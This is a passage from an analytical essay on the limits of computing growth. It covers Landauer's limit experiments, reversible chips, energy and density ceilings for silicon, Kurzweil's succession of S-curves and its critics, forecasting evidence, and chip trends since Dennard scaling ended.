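*A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the first experiment to confirm Landauer's principle, which used a one-bit memory made of a single microscopic particle. The particle sat in one of two neighbouring energy wells, which represented 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the particle towards one of them and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat released from the particle's path. The slower the erasure, the closer the average heat came to kT ln 2.

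Some later measurements were below the limit but did not violate it. In one experiment with optical tweezers, which hold a particle in a laser beam, the heat released was between 0.13 and 0.49 kT, compared with a limit of 0.69 kT. According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), the researchers could not fully control the shape of the wells, so they only partly erased the bit.

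In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) came close to the limit with a device that might work as a computer memory. They cooled a thin film of niobium to 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, where it conducts electricity without resistance. A magnetic field can pass through such a film in tiny whirlpools of current called vortices. They isolated one vortex that could rest in either of two spots a few nanometres apart, pushed it back and forth with an alternating current, and tracked its position with a magnetic microscope. They calculated the energy lost in each cycle from the lag between the push and the vortex's movement.

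Moving the vortex back and forth once between one pair of spots took as little as four times Landauer's limit for that temperature. This did not erase a bit, because a steady back-and-forth push never starts from an unknown bit. Fridman and colleagues therefore simulated a thousand erasures with the properties of the same pair. At 150,000 cycles a second, an erasure used about five times the limit. They expect roughly ten times the limit at 250 million cycles a second, which is still slower than an ordinary processor. At low frequencies the measured energy fell below the limit, but the vortex also jumped between the spots by itself, so it could not have stored a bit.

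The low temperature makes the result look better than it is. Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so at 4.2 kelvin it is 71 times lower than at room temperature. But a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature into a warm room. The two effects cancel, so the total energy used is at least five times the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators use more. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, points out that refrigeration considerably reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over current chips. Even a perfect refrigerator would cut it to about 14,000-fold.

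That would still be a huge saving, but it covers only the movement of one vortex, not the wires and circuits that control and read it. JNS's *Israeli research could pave way for more energy-efficient computing* notes that nobody has shown that a whole memory of this kind would save more energy than its cooling uses. The approach is more promising for quantum computers, which need the cold anyway.

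### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation without losing information. One suitable building block is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the first two. Because the gate also keeps those two bits, it can run backwards.

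Such gates leave many intermediate results behind, and erasing them would use up the energy the gates had saved. A reversible computer instead copies the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value. It can recover and reuse the energy it puts into each step. However, it cannot avoid all heat, because it must still erase bits corrupted by errors. If it makes ε errors per second, correcting them releases at least ε × kT ln 2 joules of heat per second.

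Reversible circuits could save energy long before chips get near Landauer's limit. Current chips use about a million times more energy per switch than the limit, and *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones, attributes this high energy use to erasure. A chip can recover the electric charge from a switch only through a conducting path. If the circuit has not undone the calculation, that path does not exist, and the chip loses the full switching energy as heat.

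Reversible chips are also larger and slower. They need extra wires to carry intermediate results and extra steps to undo them, and *RENESIS* estimates that they trade speed for energy roughly one to one. That is a poor bargain when chips cost more than electricity. According to figures from Ho and colleagues, an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, sold for $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If a reversible version used a tenth of the energy per operation but ran ten times slower, the owner would have to spend $270,000 on nine more chips to save $2,700 of electricity. Reversible chips would have to be far cheaper or lose far less speed before anyone bought them to save money.

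Ordinary silicon transistors may also be poorly suited to reversible computing. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, the physicist Daniel Loss (2026) notes that reversible circuits of this kind still move thousands of kT of energy at every node. He proposes storing bits in the spins of single electrons and rotating the spins instead of moving charge. With the energy losses he assumes for an existing device, he calculates that a gate would use about a hundred times Landauer's limit at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and that a better device could go below the limit. These figures have not come from a working computer. The start-up Vaire Computing has built a promising component for reversible chips but still needs to follow it with further demonstrations, according to t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026).

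### The limits of conventional silicon

Conventional chips will reach their limits much sooner. Ho and colleagues estimate the maximum efficiency of digital chips that store bits as electric charge and lose that charge at every switch, as nearly all chips now in use do. These chips use most of their energy to charge and discharge transistors and the wires between them.

A transistor that separated 0 from 1 by an energy of only kT ln 2 would keep flipping at random, because the heat in the chip would push it over the barrier. A reliable switch takes roughly 10 to 350 times as much energy, or between 3×10^−20 and 10^−18 joules. The number of switches per operation is estimated from a circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers with around 300 transistors. About a tenth of them switch at any time, which gives a minimum of 30. The maximum of 3,000 allows for the circuits that control the calculation.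 Counting only the energy used by the transistors, a chip could then perform between 3.3×10^14 and 1.1×10^18 operations per joule.

Wires have become the larger cost. The energy they use per operation is

C × L × N × V²,

where C is the capacitance of each metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. Each of these is hard to reduce:

- **Capacitance** has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Thinner wires have more resistance and slow the signal down, and better insulators could cut the capacitance by a factor of four at most. Moving the wires apart would help, but at the H100's clock rate even light covers only 16 centimetres per tick, so the parts have to stay close together.
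- **Length** depends on the size of the transistors. Wires could get shorter if transistors kept shrinking.
- **The number of wires** rises with the number of transistors, because each switch charges at least one.
- **Voltage** is now about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would use up the savings. Ho and colleagues allow for 0.1 volts at best.

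Combining many random values from these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7×10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. That is 470 times Forethought's figure for 2025, or nine doublings. The typical error is a factor of five in either direction, which adds or removes about two doublings. The efficiency of graphics chips has recently doubled every 2.7 years, and at that pace nine doublings would take 24 years.

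The estimate is rough, and its ranges are based on judgement as much as measurement. But even if the true limit is a hundred times higher, growth at that pace would reach it only 18 years later.

The size of atoms also limits density. Published estimates of the smallest workable gate range from 0.5 nanometres, the width of one repeating unit of the silicon crystal, to 3 nanometres. A whole transistor is usually about five times as wide as its gate, which gives a width of 2.5 to 15 nanometres. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so they are about 100 nanometres apart. On a flat chip, that leaves room for between 5 and 11 doublings of density. The industry's 2022 roadmap projects much less progress, with the distance between neighbouring gates shrinking only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which is less than one doubling of density.

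Chips can use the extra density only if they also become more efficient, because their heat has to be removed. An H100 gives off 700 watts, or 0.86 watts per square millimetre. If engineers packed the transistors 44 times more densely, at 15 nanometres, without changing the clock rate or the energy each transistor uses, the chip would give off 38 watts per square millimetre, more than half as much as the same area of the Sun's surface. Designers could slow the clock or leave most of the chip switched off, but then the extra transistors would add little speed. So for a chip of a given size, the limit on operations per joule also limits operations per second.

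Neither cheap electricity nor cheap manufacturing can remove this limit. Ho and colleagues observe that if the price of power stays the same, a fixed budget buys a fixed maximum of computing, however little the chips cost. Their analysis excludes reversible circuits, optical connections, analogue computing, memory that does its own calculations, and carbon nanotubes. The present method of building computers therefore has nine doublings left, and premise 2 requires a successor to that method for any growth beyond them.

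### More power at the same efficiency

When total computing grows through more chips instead of better ones, the limit is the supply of energy. Velaura AI, citing the International Energy Agency, says AI-related electricity demand is projected to more than double to over 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. This implies that demand today is about half of 945 terawatt-hours a year, or a steady 50 gigawatts. That is too high for AI alone but about right for all data centres together, since by Forethought's figures data centres use 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and AI accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of that.

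The Earth intercepts about 1.7×10^17 watts of sunlight, which is 3.5 million times as much. If the efficiency of chips stayed the same and data-centre power kept doubling, it would reach that level after

log₂(1.7×10^17 / 5×10^10) ≈ 22

doublings. At two years each, this would take 44 years. After the first six or seven doublings, or about 13 years, data centres would use as much electricity as the whole world generates today. After 22, nothing would be left for crops, even if solar panels wasted no light. Capturing the entire output of the Sun would add 31 more doublings, or 62 years. The present shortages of electricity for data centres are a much nearer obstacle, but they come from the speed of construction and not from the supply of sunlight.

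Total computing is efficiency multiplied by power, so the doublings in each add up. If conventional silicon reached its efficiency limit and ran on all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, total computing could double 31 times. With computers at Landauer's limit, it could double about 43 times.

Forethought makes a similar calculation for AI alone. It estimates that AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000 times. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI 300,000 times, or by 18 doublings. Better chips could multiply the computing done with that energy by a million before they reached Landauer's limit. The total increase possible on Earth would then be eleven orders of magnitude, or about 37 doublings, and solar power from space could add nine more orders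 of magnitude.

Forethought adds another twelve orders of magnitude for better software, which physics does not limit in the same way. It estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 operations, while training a future AI model might take 10^29. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore save five orders of magnitude. Forethought expects 4 to 10 more from improving on the brain, which learns from poor data and has to satisfy biological constraints. This software estimate is much less certain than the hardware limits, because it assumes that an operation in an AI model is equivalent to one in a brain, and because no law of physics fixes how far the brain's methods can be improved. Forethought also leaves out regulation, diminishing returns and other human constraints, any of which could stop growth well before the physical limits do.

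## Whether a new technology takes over when an old one stalls

Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional silicon has about nine doublings of efficiency left, so any growth beyond that under premise 2 depends on a successor technology. Kurzweil expects one to arrive and start a new S-curve, as he thinks has happened four times before. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the economics of reading genomes, also describes the decades-long trends in chips and hard drives as several S-curves added together.

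### How S-curves can form a straight line

Suppose three technologies follow logistic curves with ceilings of 32, 1,024 and 32,768 units of computing per dollar, each 32 times the one before. Each technology's computing per dollar doubles every year while it is far below the ceiling. The second and third technologies each reach half their ceiling ten years after the previous one reached half of its own. Buyers choose whichever offers the most computing per dollar at the time.

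| Year | Technology A | Technology B | Technology C | Best available | Steady doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 0.03 | 16 | 16 |
| 13 | 31 | 31 | 1 | 31 | 91 |
| 18 | 32 | 512 | 32 | 512 | 512 |
| 23 | 32 | 993 | 993 | 993 | 2,896 |
| 28 | 32 | 1,023 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

The best available technology never falls more than three times below steady doubling. On a graph that covers twelve powers of ten, a dip of that size is hard to see, and the points seem to lie on a straight line. If D is the number of years between technologies and r is the ratio of each ceiling to the last, the long-run doubling time is

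D / log₂ r,

which here is 10 / 5, or two years.

The line stays straight only while D and r stay constant. If technology C came ten years late, the best available technology would stay at about 1,000 from year 23 to year 33. If each ceiling were only four times the last, the doubling time would lengthen to five years. If the ratio kept shrinking towards 1, the whole stack would level off, which is what Modis expects. Kurzweil's accelerating growth requires successors to arrive at ever shorter intervals or to raise the ceiling by ever larger ratios.

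A newcomer also has to improve faster than the trend it is meant to sustain. In year 18, technology C delivers a sixteenth of what B delivers for the same money. It catches up only because it doubles every year while the long-run trend doubles every two years, and until then somebody has to pay for an inferior product. Portable radios provided that early market for the transistor. Moore was doubtful about a rival to silicon because it would have to match decades of investment more or less in one step, which amounts to doubting that anyone would still buy an inferior product while it improved.

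### Tuomi's case against the usual versions of Moore's Law

A new technology would have little to continue if the current one had never grown exponentially. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argued that there was no end to the law in sight because "it never was valid". He fitted trends to the transistor counts of Intel's processors and found that the counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

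Over the whole period, the record looks much more regular. Tuomi's figures run from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in the Pentium 4 of 2000. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 2.04 years, almost exactly the rate that Moore gave in 1975. The popular 18-month version overshoots the Pentium 4 by about 1.4 billion transistors. Tuomi therefore refutes the 18-month doubling and shows that the pace was uneven, but his data still support an average doubling time of about two years.

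He has a better point about what the transistors were for. In 1998 Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later a version with 19 million. The extra transistors were memory that had previously been on separate chips. By 2001 most of the transistors on a Pentium 4 were memory too. So part of the recovery in the transistor count came from moving components onto the processor, which speeds up a computer but does not increase its capacity for arithmetic in proportion.

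Tuomi also looked at prices. In studies published by the early 1990s, computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year, too slowly for the claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months. But he miscalculated the halving times by treating the yearly falls as rises. Desktop computers became 41 per cent cheaper each year from 1994 to 1999, which Tuomi gives as a halving in 24 months. That is how long a quantity growing by 41 per cent a year takes to double. A price falling at that rate halves in 16 months, so on this estimate prices fell faster in those years than the 18-month claim he rejected. Tuomi also cites an estimate by the economist Ariel Pakes that prices fell by only 17 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000, which is a halving in 45 months. Whether the claim holds therefore depends heavily on how economists adjust for quality, and Tuomi was right that they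 had not settled the matter.

### When the growth began

The economist William Nordhaus avoided this problem by measuring what machines could do. For *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he collected data on 253 devices, from the abacus to the computers of 2006. His unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He rated early machines by how long they took to add and later ones by their performance on standard test programs. He estimated that the cost of a calculation had fallen by a factor of seven trillion since 1850.

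Almost all of that fall came after 1944. The table gives the rates from his statistical fit, converted to ordinary percentages.

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
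| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

Before the Second World War, the best machines were between ten and 100 times as fast as a person, and progress was about as quick as in the economy as a whole. Nordhaus's fitted rate for those years is too small to distinguish from zero, while Kurzweil and Moravec both estimate that computing per dollar doubled every three or four years in roughly the same period. One likely reason for the difference is that Nordhaus counts labour and running costs as well as the price of the machine, and every adding machine needed a clerk to operate it. He considers his pre-1945 figures subject to large errors, so they do not settle the question, but the disagreement means that a century of exponential growth is not an established fact.

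The series are not independent either. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) notes that much of the data in an earlier version of Nordhaus's study came from Moravec. Moravec, Kurzweil and Nordhaus agree about the years after 1945 partly because they plotted the same machines.

Growth after 1945 was fast but far from smooth. The rate fell in each of the next three decades and then more than tripled. Nordhaus could not find the cause of the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s. A stack of S-curves would produce roughly this pattern of slow decline and sudden recovery, whereas Kurzweil's smoothly accelerating curve would not. But the dates match the changes of technology poorly. Integrated circuits spread during the slowdown, and the microprocessor was 14 years old when the recovery began.

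Nordhaus's results also depend on the choice of test. He compared two sets of test programs on the same 30 machines over eleven months. One showed performance per dollar improving by 24 per cent a year and the other by 38 per cent, and the publishers of the tests could not explain the gap. That much uncertainty matters little over sixty years of growth, but it can easily hide a slowdown of a few years or make one appear where there was none.

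### Whether the milestones were selected

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier became suspicious of Kurzweil's graphs when both spoke at an event in Atlanta. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he asks whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. He argues that a pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Lanier thinks that inference is worthless and that Kurzweil's is of the same kind. He adds that dinosaurs once grew rapidly in a race for size, and a dinosaur who extrapolated would have expected descendants as big as the universe. That race ended, and the evolutionary races that followed were not for size.

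Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replies that the trends become clearer as he adds more machines. He asks whether Lanier really thinks a calculator from 1901 offers better value than a computer from 2001. He answers the point about dinosaurs by arguing that greater size may or may not help an animal, but more computing for the same money is always an advantage, so the pressure to improve never goes away.

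The reply about the dinosaurs is good, but it explains only why people keep wanting better computers, not why they keep finding them. The reply about the calculator doesn't answer the charge, because it shows only that computers improved between 1901 and 2001, which nobody disputes. A century of slow growth followed by a burst would pass the same test. Nordhaus's 253 devices are a better defence. They make it hard to believe that the growth since 1945 comes from picking favourable machines, though for the years before 1945 they support Lanier.

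Lanier's charge also applies to the division into paradigms. Kurzweil has five, while Nordhaus lists seven stages, including calculation by hand and purely mechanical machines. In Nordhaus's data, relay computers date from 1939 to 1944 and vacuum-tube computers begin in 1942. Engineers hardly had time to reach the relay's limits before they replaced it with tubes, which they adopted because tubes were much faster. Integrated circuits still used transistors but changed how manufacturers made and connected them. Of Kurzweil's four replacements, only the change from tubes to transistors closely fits his account, in which an old technology reaches its limits and a different one takes over.

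### What four replacements can prove

Even if all four count, four is a small sample. Suppose each replacement had the same independent chance p of arriving in time. The probability of four successes in a row is then p⁴, which is still about 5 per cent when p is only 47 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, the record is therefore compatible with a process that works about half the time. Laplace's rule of succession, a more generous method, starts by treating every value of p as equally likely. After four successes, it gives a 5/6 chance that the next replacement will arrive in time and a 5/8 chance that the next three all will.

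Both calculations make the theory look stronger than it should, because people chose computing as the example after it had succeeded. A fair sample would include technologies that stalled without a successor. Kurzweil concedes one example, transport, which he says is resting at the top of an S-curve. He explains that telephones and virtual meetings have met many of the needs that people once travelled for, which removed the pressure for a new method. That may be true, but it means that a technology can stop at its ceiling when demand goes elsewhere, so the succession of S-curves is a tendency, not a law, and depends on customer demand.

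### Gains beyond the chip

Another explanation for the long trend, which relies less on new devices, is that computing improves at three levels: the chip, the complete system, and the community of people who buy and use computers. When one level stalls, the others can still improve, although each level can also hold the others back.

The fastest supercomputers sped up about a trillionfold between 1965 and 2015, doubling every 15 months. Moore's two-year doubling would have given a factor of only 34 million. The remaining factor of 30,000 came from faster circuits and more processors, along with the money to buy them.

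Using many processors works because of a change in the kind of problem. By Amdahl's law, a program that must do a tenth of its work in sequence runs only 9.2 times faster on 100 processors. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger problems. If the sequential part takes a tenth of the time and each processor handles its own share of the data, 100 processors complete

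0.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1

times as much work in the same time. Web searches and the training of AI models divide up well in this way. When clock rates stopped rising, designers could therefore add processing cores without waiting for a replacement for the transistor.

Market adoption follows the word-of-mouth S-curve that Modis describes. Chip makers depend on the early, exponential part of that curve because the cost of a new factory doubles about every four years (Rock's law), and they have to sell enough chips to pay for it. Tuomi found that new markets had repeatedly made up for a lack of demand: calculators first, then minicomputers and mainframes, the personal computer in the 1980s and the web in the 1990s. He thought in 2002 that this was about to stop, but AI has since become another such market. Chip makers could not have planned for it, which supports Tuomi's view that their growth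 depends on inventions made outside the industry.

### How well past trends predict later ones

Lanier and Kurzweil argued from examples, but the general question of how long technological trends last is open to testing. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did so with data on 62 technologies, including chemicals, beer, electricity and computer hardware. They pretended to stand at a past date, fitted a rule to the earlier data, and compared its forecasts with what happened next. They tested six rules, of which two did best:

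- Moore's law in a generalised form, which says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year.
- Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 for aircraft.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind because production also tended to grow exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/g, so both laws hold at once. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that in the vast majority of cases the two laws' forecasts also err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement adds little evidence that a forecast is right.

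Moore's law and Wright's law give different predictions when growth in production slows. Suppose that cost has halved every two years while cumulative production doubled every year. If cumulative production then takes four years to double, Moore's law still predicts that cost will halve every two years, while Wright's law predicts that it will halve every eight. For computing, this is another form of the finite-resources objection, because production cannot outgrow the economy forever.

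Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the errors grow. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with a trend:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. A forecast goes wrong for two reasons. The shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has only an estimate of μ, so a small mistake in the slope grows with every year. If the estimate comes from m yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

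τ + τ²/m.

With five years of changes, the typical error at 20 years is about nine times that at one year.

Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each made from six years of data. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicts, but were larger than independent shocks would produce, so they allowed a shock in one year to carry over into the next. The table applies that version to their estimates for the transistor, whose cost fell by an average of 39 per cent a year over 38 years of data.

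| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | 95% range, either way | The same range in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | A factor of 1.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 12-fold | A factor of 4.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 150-fold | A factor of 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | A factor of 37 | 7 |

The forecast of cost soon becomes very uncertain, but the forecast of the date stays fairly precise. At the average pace, a factor of 37 is only seven years of progress. This is the defensible version of Moravec's and Kurzweil's claim that errors in their estimates hardly matter, and it holds only as long as the process that generated the data continues.

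*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's Law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014 and used it to forecast the next four years. All the later counts fell within the predicted range, but four years is only two doublings. The review also covers a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which costs fell faster than both experts and extrapolations had predicted.

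These results give Kurzweil only limited support. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the period could not have known which ones to drop. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this. The tests give good grounds for extrapolating for a decade or so from a trend that is still holding. But because each test follows a single product, such as a transistor or a solar panel, they do not measure how often a different technology takes over on schedule when a trend ends.

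### The successors to flat silicon

Kurzweil's forecast about the next replacement can now be checked. In 2001 he said that flat integrated circuits would reach their limits in 10 to 15 years and that dozens of projects were already pioneering the sixth paradigm, computing in three dimensions. He had been more specific in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where he expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a prominent form of circuitry by 2019.

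Kurzweil's forecast was wrong about both technologies. Flat silicon lasted longer than he predicted, with transistor counts still close to Moore's rate in 2021, and carbon nanotubes did not replace it. A carbon nanotube is a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms that can act as the channel of a transistor. In 2019 Gage Hills and colleagues at MIT built a working 16-bit processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion silicon transistors, a gap of more than 22 doublings. The two errors offset each other, because nobody needed a successor to silicon by the date Kurzweil had set. This does not count as a fifth replacement, since the growth continued through luck or good engineering in silicon.

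Picking the successor in advance seems especially hard. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines the breakthrough technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* has announced, and finds the magazine's forecasts poor. It attributes this to an emphasis on new science, and suggests watching electronic components that are already improving fast. Nanotubes were always a doubtful choice by that standard.

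Quantum computers can outperform silicon chips, but only on some problems. They store information in quantum states that can combine many possibilities, and a suitable algorithm makes the wrong answers cancel out. Such algorithms exist for factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. Nobody knows of a comparable gain for most of what computers do, including the arithmetic in today's AI models, so quantum computers add to general computing rather than replace it.

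Light now carries data between machines in data centres, but computing with it is much harder. In a transistor, one electrical signal controls another, whereas beams of light normally pass through each other without effect. Optical processors can accelerate one kind of task, multiplying large tables of numbers, which is useful for AI. They still depend on electronics to store the numbers and to convert them into light and back.

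Stacked silicon is the only candidate in wide general use, and it supports part of Kurzweil's forecast. Flash memory chips have more than 200 layers of cells, AI chips sit beside stacks of memory, and since 2022 AMD has sold processors with extra memory on top. Nearly all of this is memory, which gives off little heat. If two H100s were stacked and run at full power, they would have to lose twice the heat through the same surface. Stacking also saves less money than shrinking did, because a manufacturer has to make every layer. Ten layers hold ten times as many components as one, a gain of 3.3 doublings, but they need roughly ten times the processing. Shorter wires between the layers do save energy, but stacking is still a way to get more from silicon transistors, and the same limits apply to how little energy each can use.

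In practice, a different chip design in the same material, silicon, took over. Graphics chips, which perform thousands of simple operations side by side, replaced ordinary processors for AI, and companies began to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying machines. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) find that, counting new types of chip and cloud computing, the cost of computation kept falling rapidly this century, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. New methods can therefore sustain growth without a new kind of device, but Ho and colleagues' limit on conventional silicon also applies to graphics chips.

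## What chips have done since 2005 and how each side reads it

For thirty years, making transistors smaller also made them faster without producing more heat per unit of area, a pattern called Dennard scaling. When it failed in the mid-2000s, ordinary processors lost their easiest source of speed, which is why graphics chips took over much of computing. Since then, component counts, speed, efficiency and price have improved at different rates.

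### Why the voltage stopped falling

Under Dennard's rules, engineers who shrink a transistor also lower its operating voltage and its threshold, the voltage at which it switches on. But a transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and at room temperature this leakage rises at least tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 volts therefore multiplies the leakage by about 46. The random thermal motion of electrons sets the 60-millivolt limit, so better manufacturing cannot reduce it.

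Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate. By the mid-2000s this layer was only a few atoms thick, about 1.2 nanometres, and electrons tunnelled through it. Intel eliminated most of this leakage in 2007 by using a thicker layer of a hafnium-based material, but every mass-produced transistor is still subject to the 60-millivolt rule.

Engineers therefore stopped lowering the threshold. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold, so it almost stopped falling too. It was about 1.2 volts in 2005 and is about 0.7 volts now. If it had kept falling by a factor of 1.4 every two years, it would have reached 0.04 volts by 2025, close to the theoretical minimum for switching.

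A transistor's switching power is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock rate. The table shows how each quantity changes over one generation, in which twice as many transistors fit into the same area.

| | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, rising clock | Fixed voltage, fixed clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | Same | Same |
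| Clock rate | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | Same |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | Same | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power per unit of area | Same | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Raising clock speeds would have doubled the heat from each square millimetre with every generation, so designers held them near 4 gigahertz. On the old trend, they would be well over 100 gigahertz today.

In imec's *Vision technologies to extend semiconductor scaling* (2017), An Steegen of imec, a Belgian chip research institute, said that the industry had left the "happy scaling era" 10 to 12 years earlier. In that era, each generation doubled the transistors per unit of area for the same cost. Afterward, the number of transistors still doubled, Steegen said, but shrinking them brought smaller and smaller benefits.

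### Many cores and dark silicon

A slower clock lets a chip run at a lower voltage. If clock and voltage fall together, power falls with the cube of the clock rate, so two cores at 80 per cent of full speed use about as much power as one core at full speed. Together they can do up to 1.6 times as much work if the program can divide its work between the cores. Intel and AMD began selling desktop processors with two cores in 2005, and the number of cores has grown since.

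Adding cores did not solve the heat problem either. Even if voltage and clock speed stay fixed, power per unit of area rises 1.4-fold with each generation. With the same cooling, a chip can therefore run only 71 per cent of its transistors at once after one generation, and 25 per cent after four. Engineers call the transistors that must stay off dark silicon, as New Space Economy's *The Long Tug of War Between Computing Power and Energy* (2026) explains.

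In 2011 Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues calculated how much this would limit performance. They expected more than half of a chip to be dark, or powered off, at the 8-nanometre generation. They also projected that by 2024 programs that divide well across many cores would run only about eight times faster, compared with 32 times faster if speed had doubled every generation.

The forecast covered chips made of general-purpose cores. Dark silicon made specialized circuits more attractive. A circuit that does only one job wastes space when that job isn't needed, but this matters less on a chip that can't power its whole area at once anyway. Phone chips gained separate circuits for video and photographs, and graphics chips gained circuits for neural network arithmetic.

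### Transistor counts and density

Koomey concludes from data on processors from 1975 to 2025 that Moore's Law is slowing. He and his colleagues at MIT took the geometric mean of the transistor counts for each year, fitted a trend and compared it with a doubling every two years. Other researchers have had little chance to check this. MIT had promised to launch the underlying database by early 2025, but in October 2026 Koomey said its official release would come the following month.

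The result and the record up to 2021, in which the count doubled every 2.03 years, can both be true because they cover different processors. The record compares the first microprocessor with one of the largest processors of 2021, while Koomey averages over all the processors of a year. The average count grows more slowly when manufacturers bring out more small, cheap models, even if the count on the largest ones grows as fast as before.

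More recently, growth in the largest chips has slowed too, at least by Moore's definition, which counts the components on one piece of silicon. Nvidia's 2022 H100 has 80 billion transistors. Its 2024 successor, Blackwell, has 208 billion, but on two pieces of silicon that work as one, with 104 billion on each. At that pace, the count per piece doubles in a little over five years, while the count per product doubles in a year and a half. Nvidia joined two pieces because it could not make one much larger. The machines that print chips can expose about 858 square millimetres at a time, and the H100 already covers 814. Making chips larger contributed a factor of 20 to Moore's growth up to 1975, but it can now add almost nothing more unless manufacturers join several pieces together.

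The newest generation of transistors has brought only a modest gain in density. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025. Compared with the version of its 3-nanometre process from two years earlier, TSMC gives these improvements:

- 10 to 15 per cent more speed at the same power, or 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed
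- about 15 per cent more transistors in the same area

If every generation were like this one, density would take about ten years to double. This generation may not be typical, because TSMC also wrapped the transistor's gate around all sides of the channel, a change that mainly saves power.

imec's roadmap suggests that density will keep growing slowly. Nothing on a 2-nanometre chip actually measures 2 nanometres, as Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) points out, because the names of generations have become marketing. Two real dimensions matter more. The gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, and the cell height is the other dimension of a standard logic cell, the small block of transistors from which designers assemble a chip. The table combines these figures with the dates and dimensions in TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends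 to A3 by 2038* (2026). The last column assumes that a cell's area is proportional to gate pitch times cell height.

| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Cells per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 ("2 nanometres") | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 ("1.4 nanometres") | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A5 ("0.5 nanometres") | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 ("0.3 nanometres") | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

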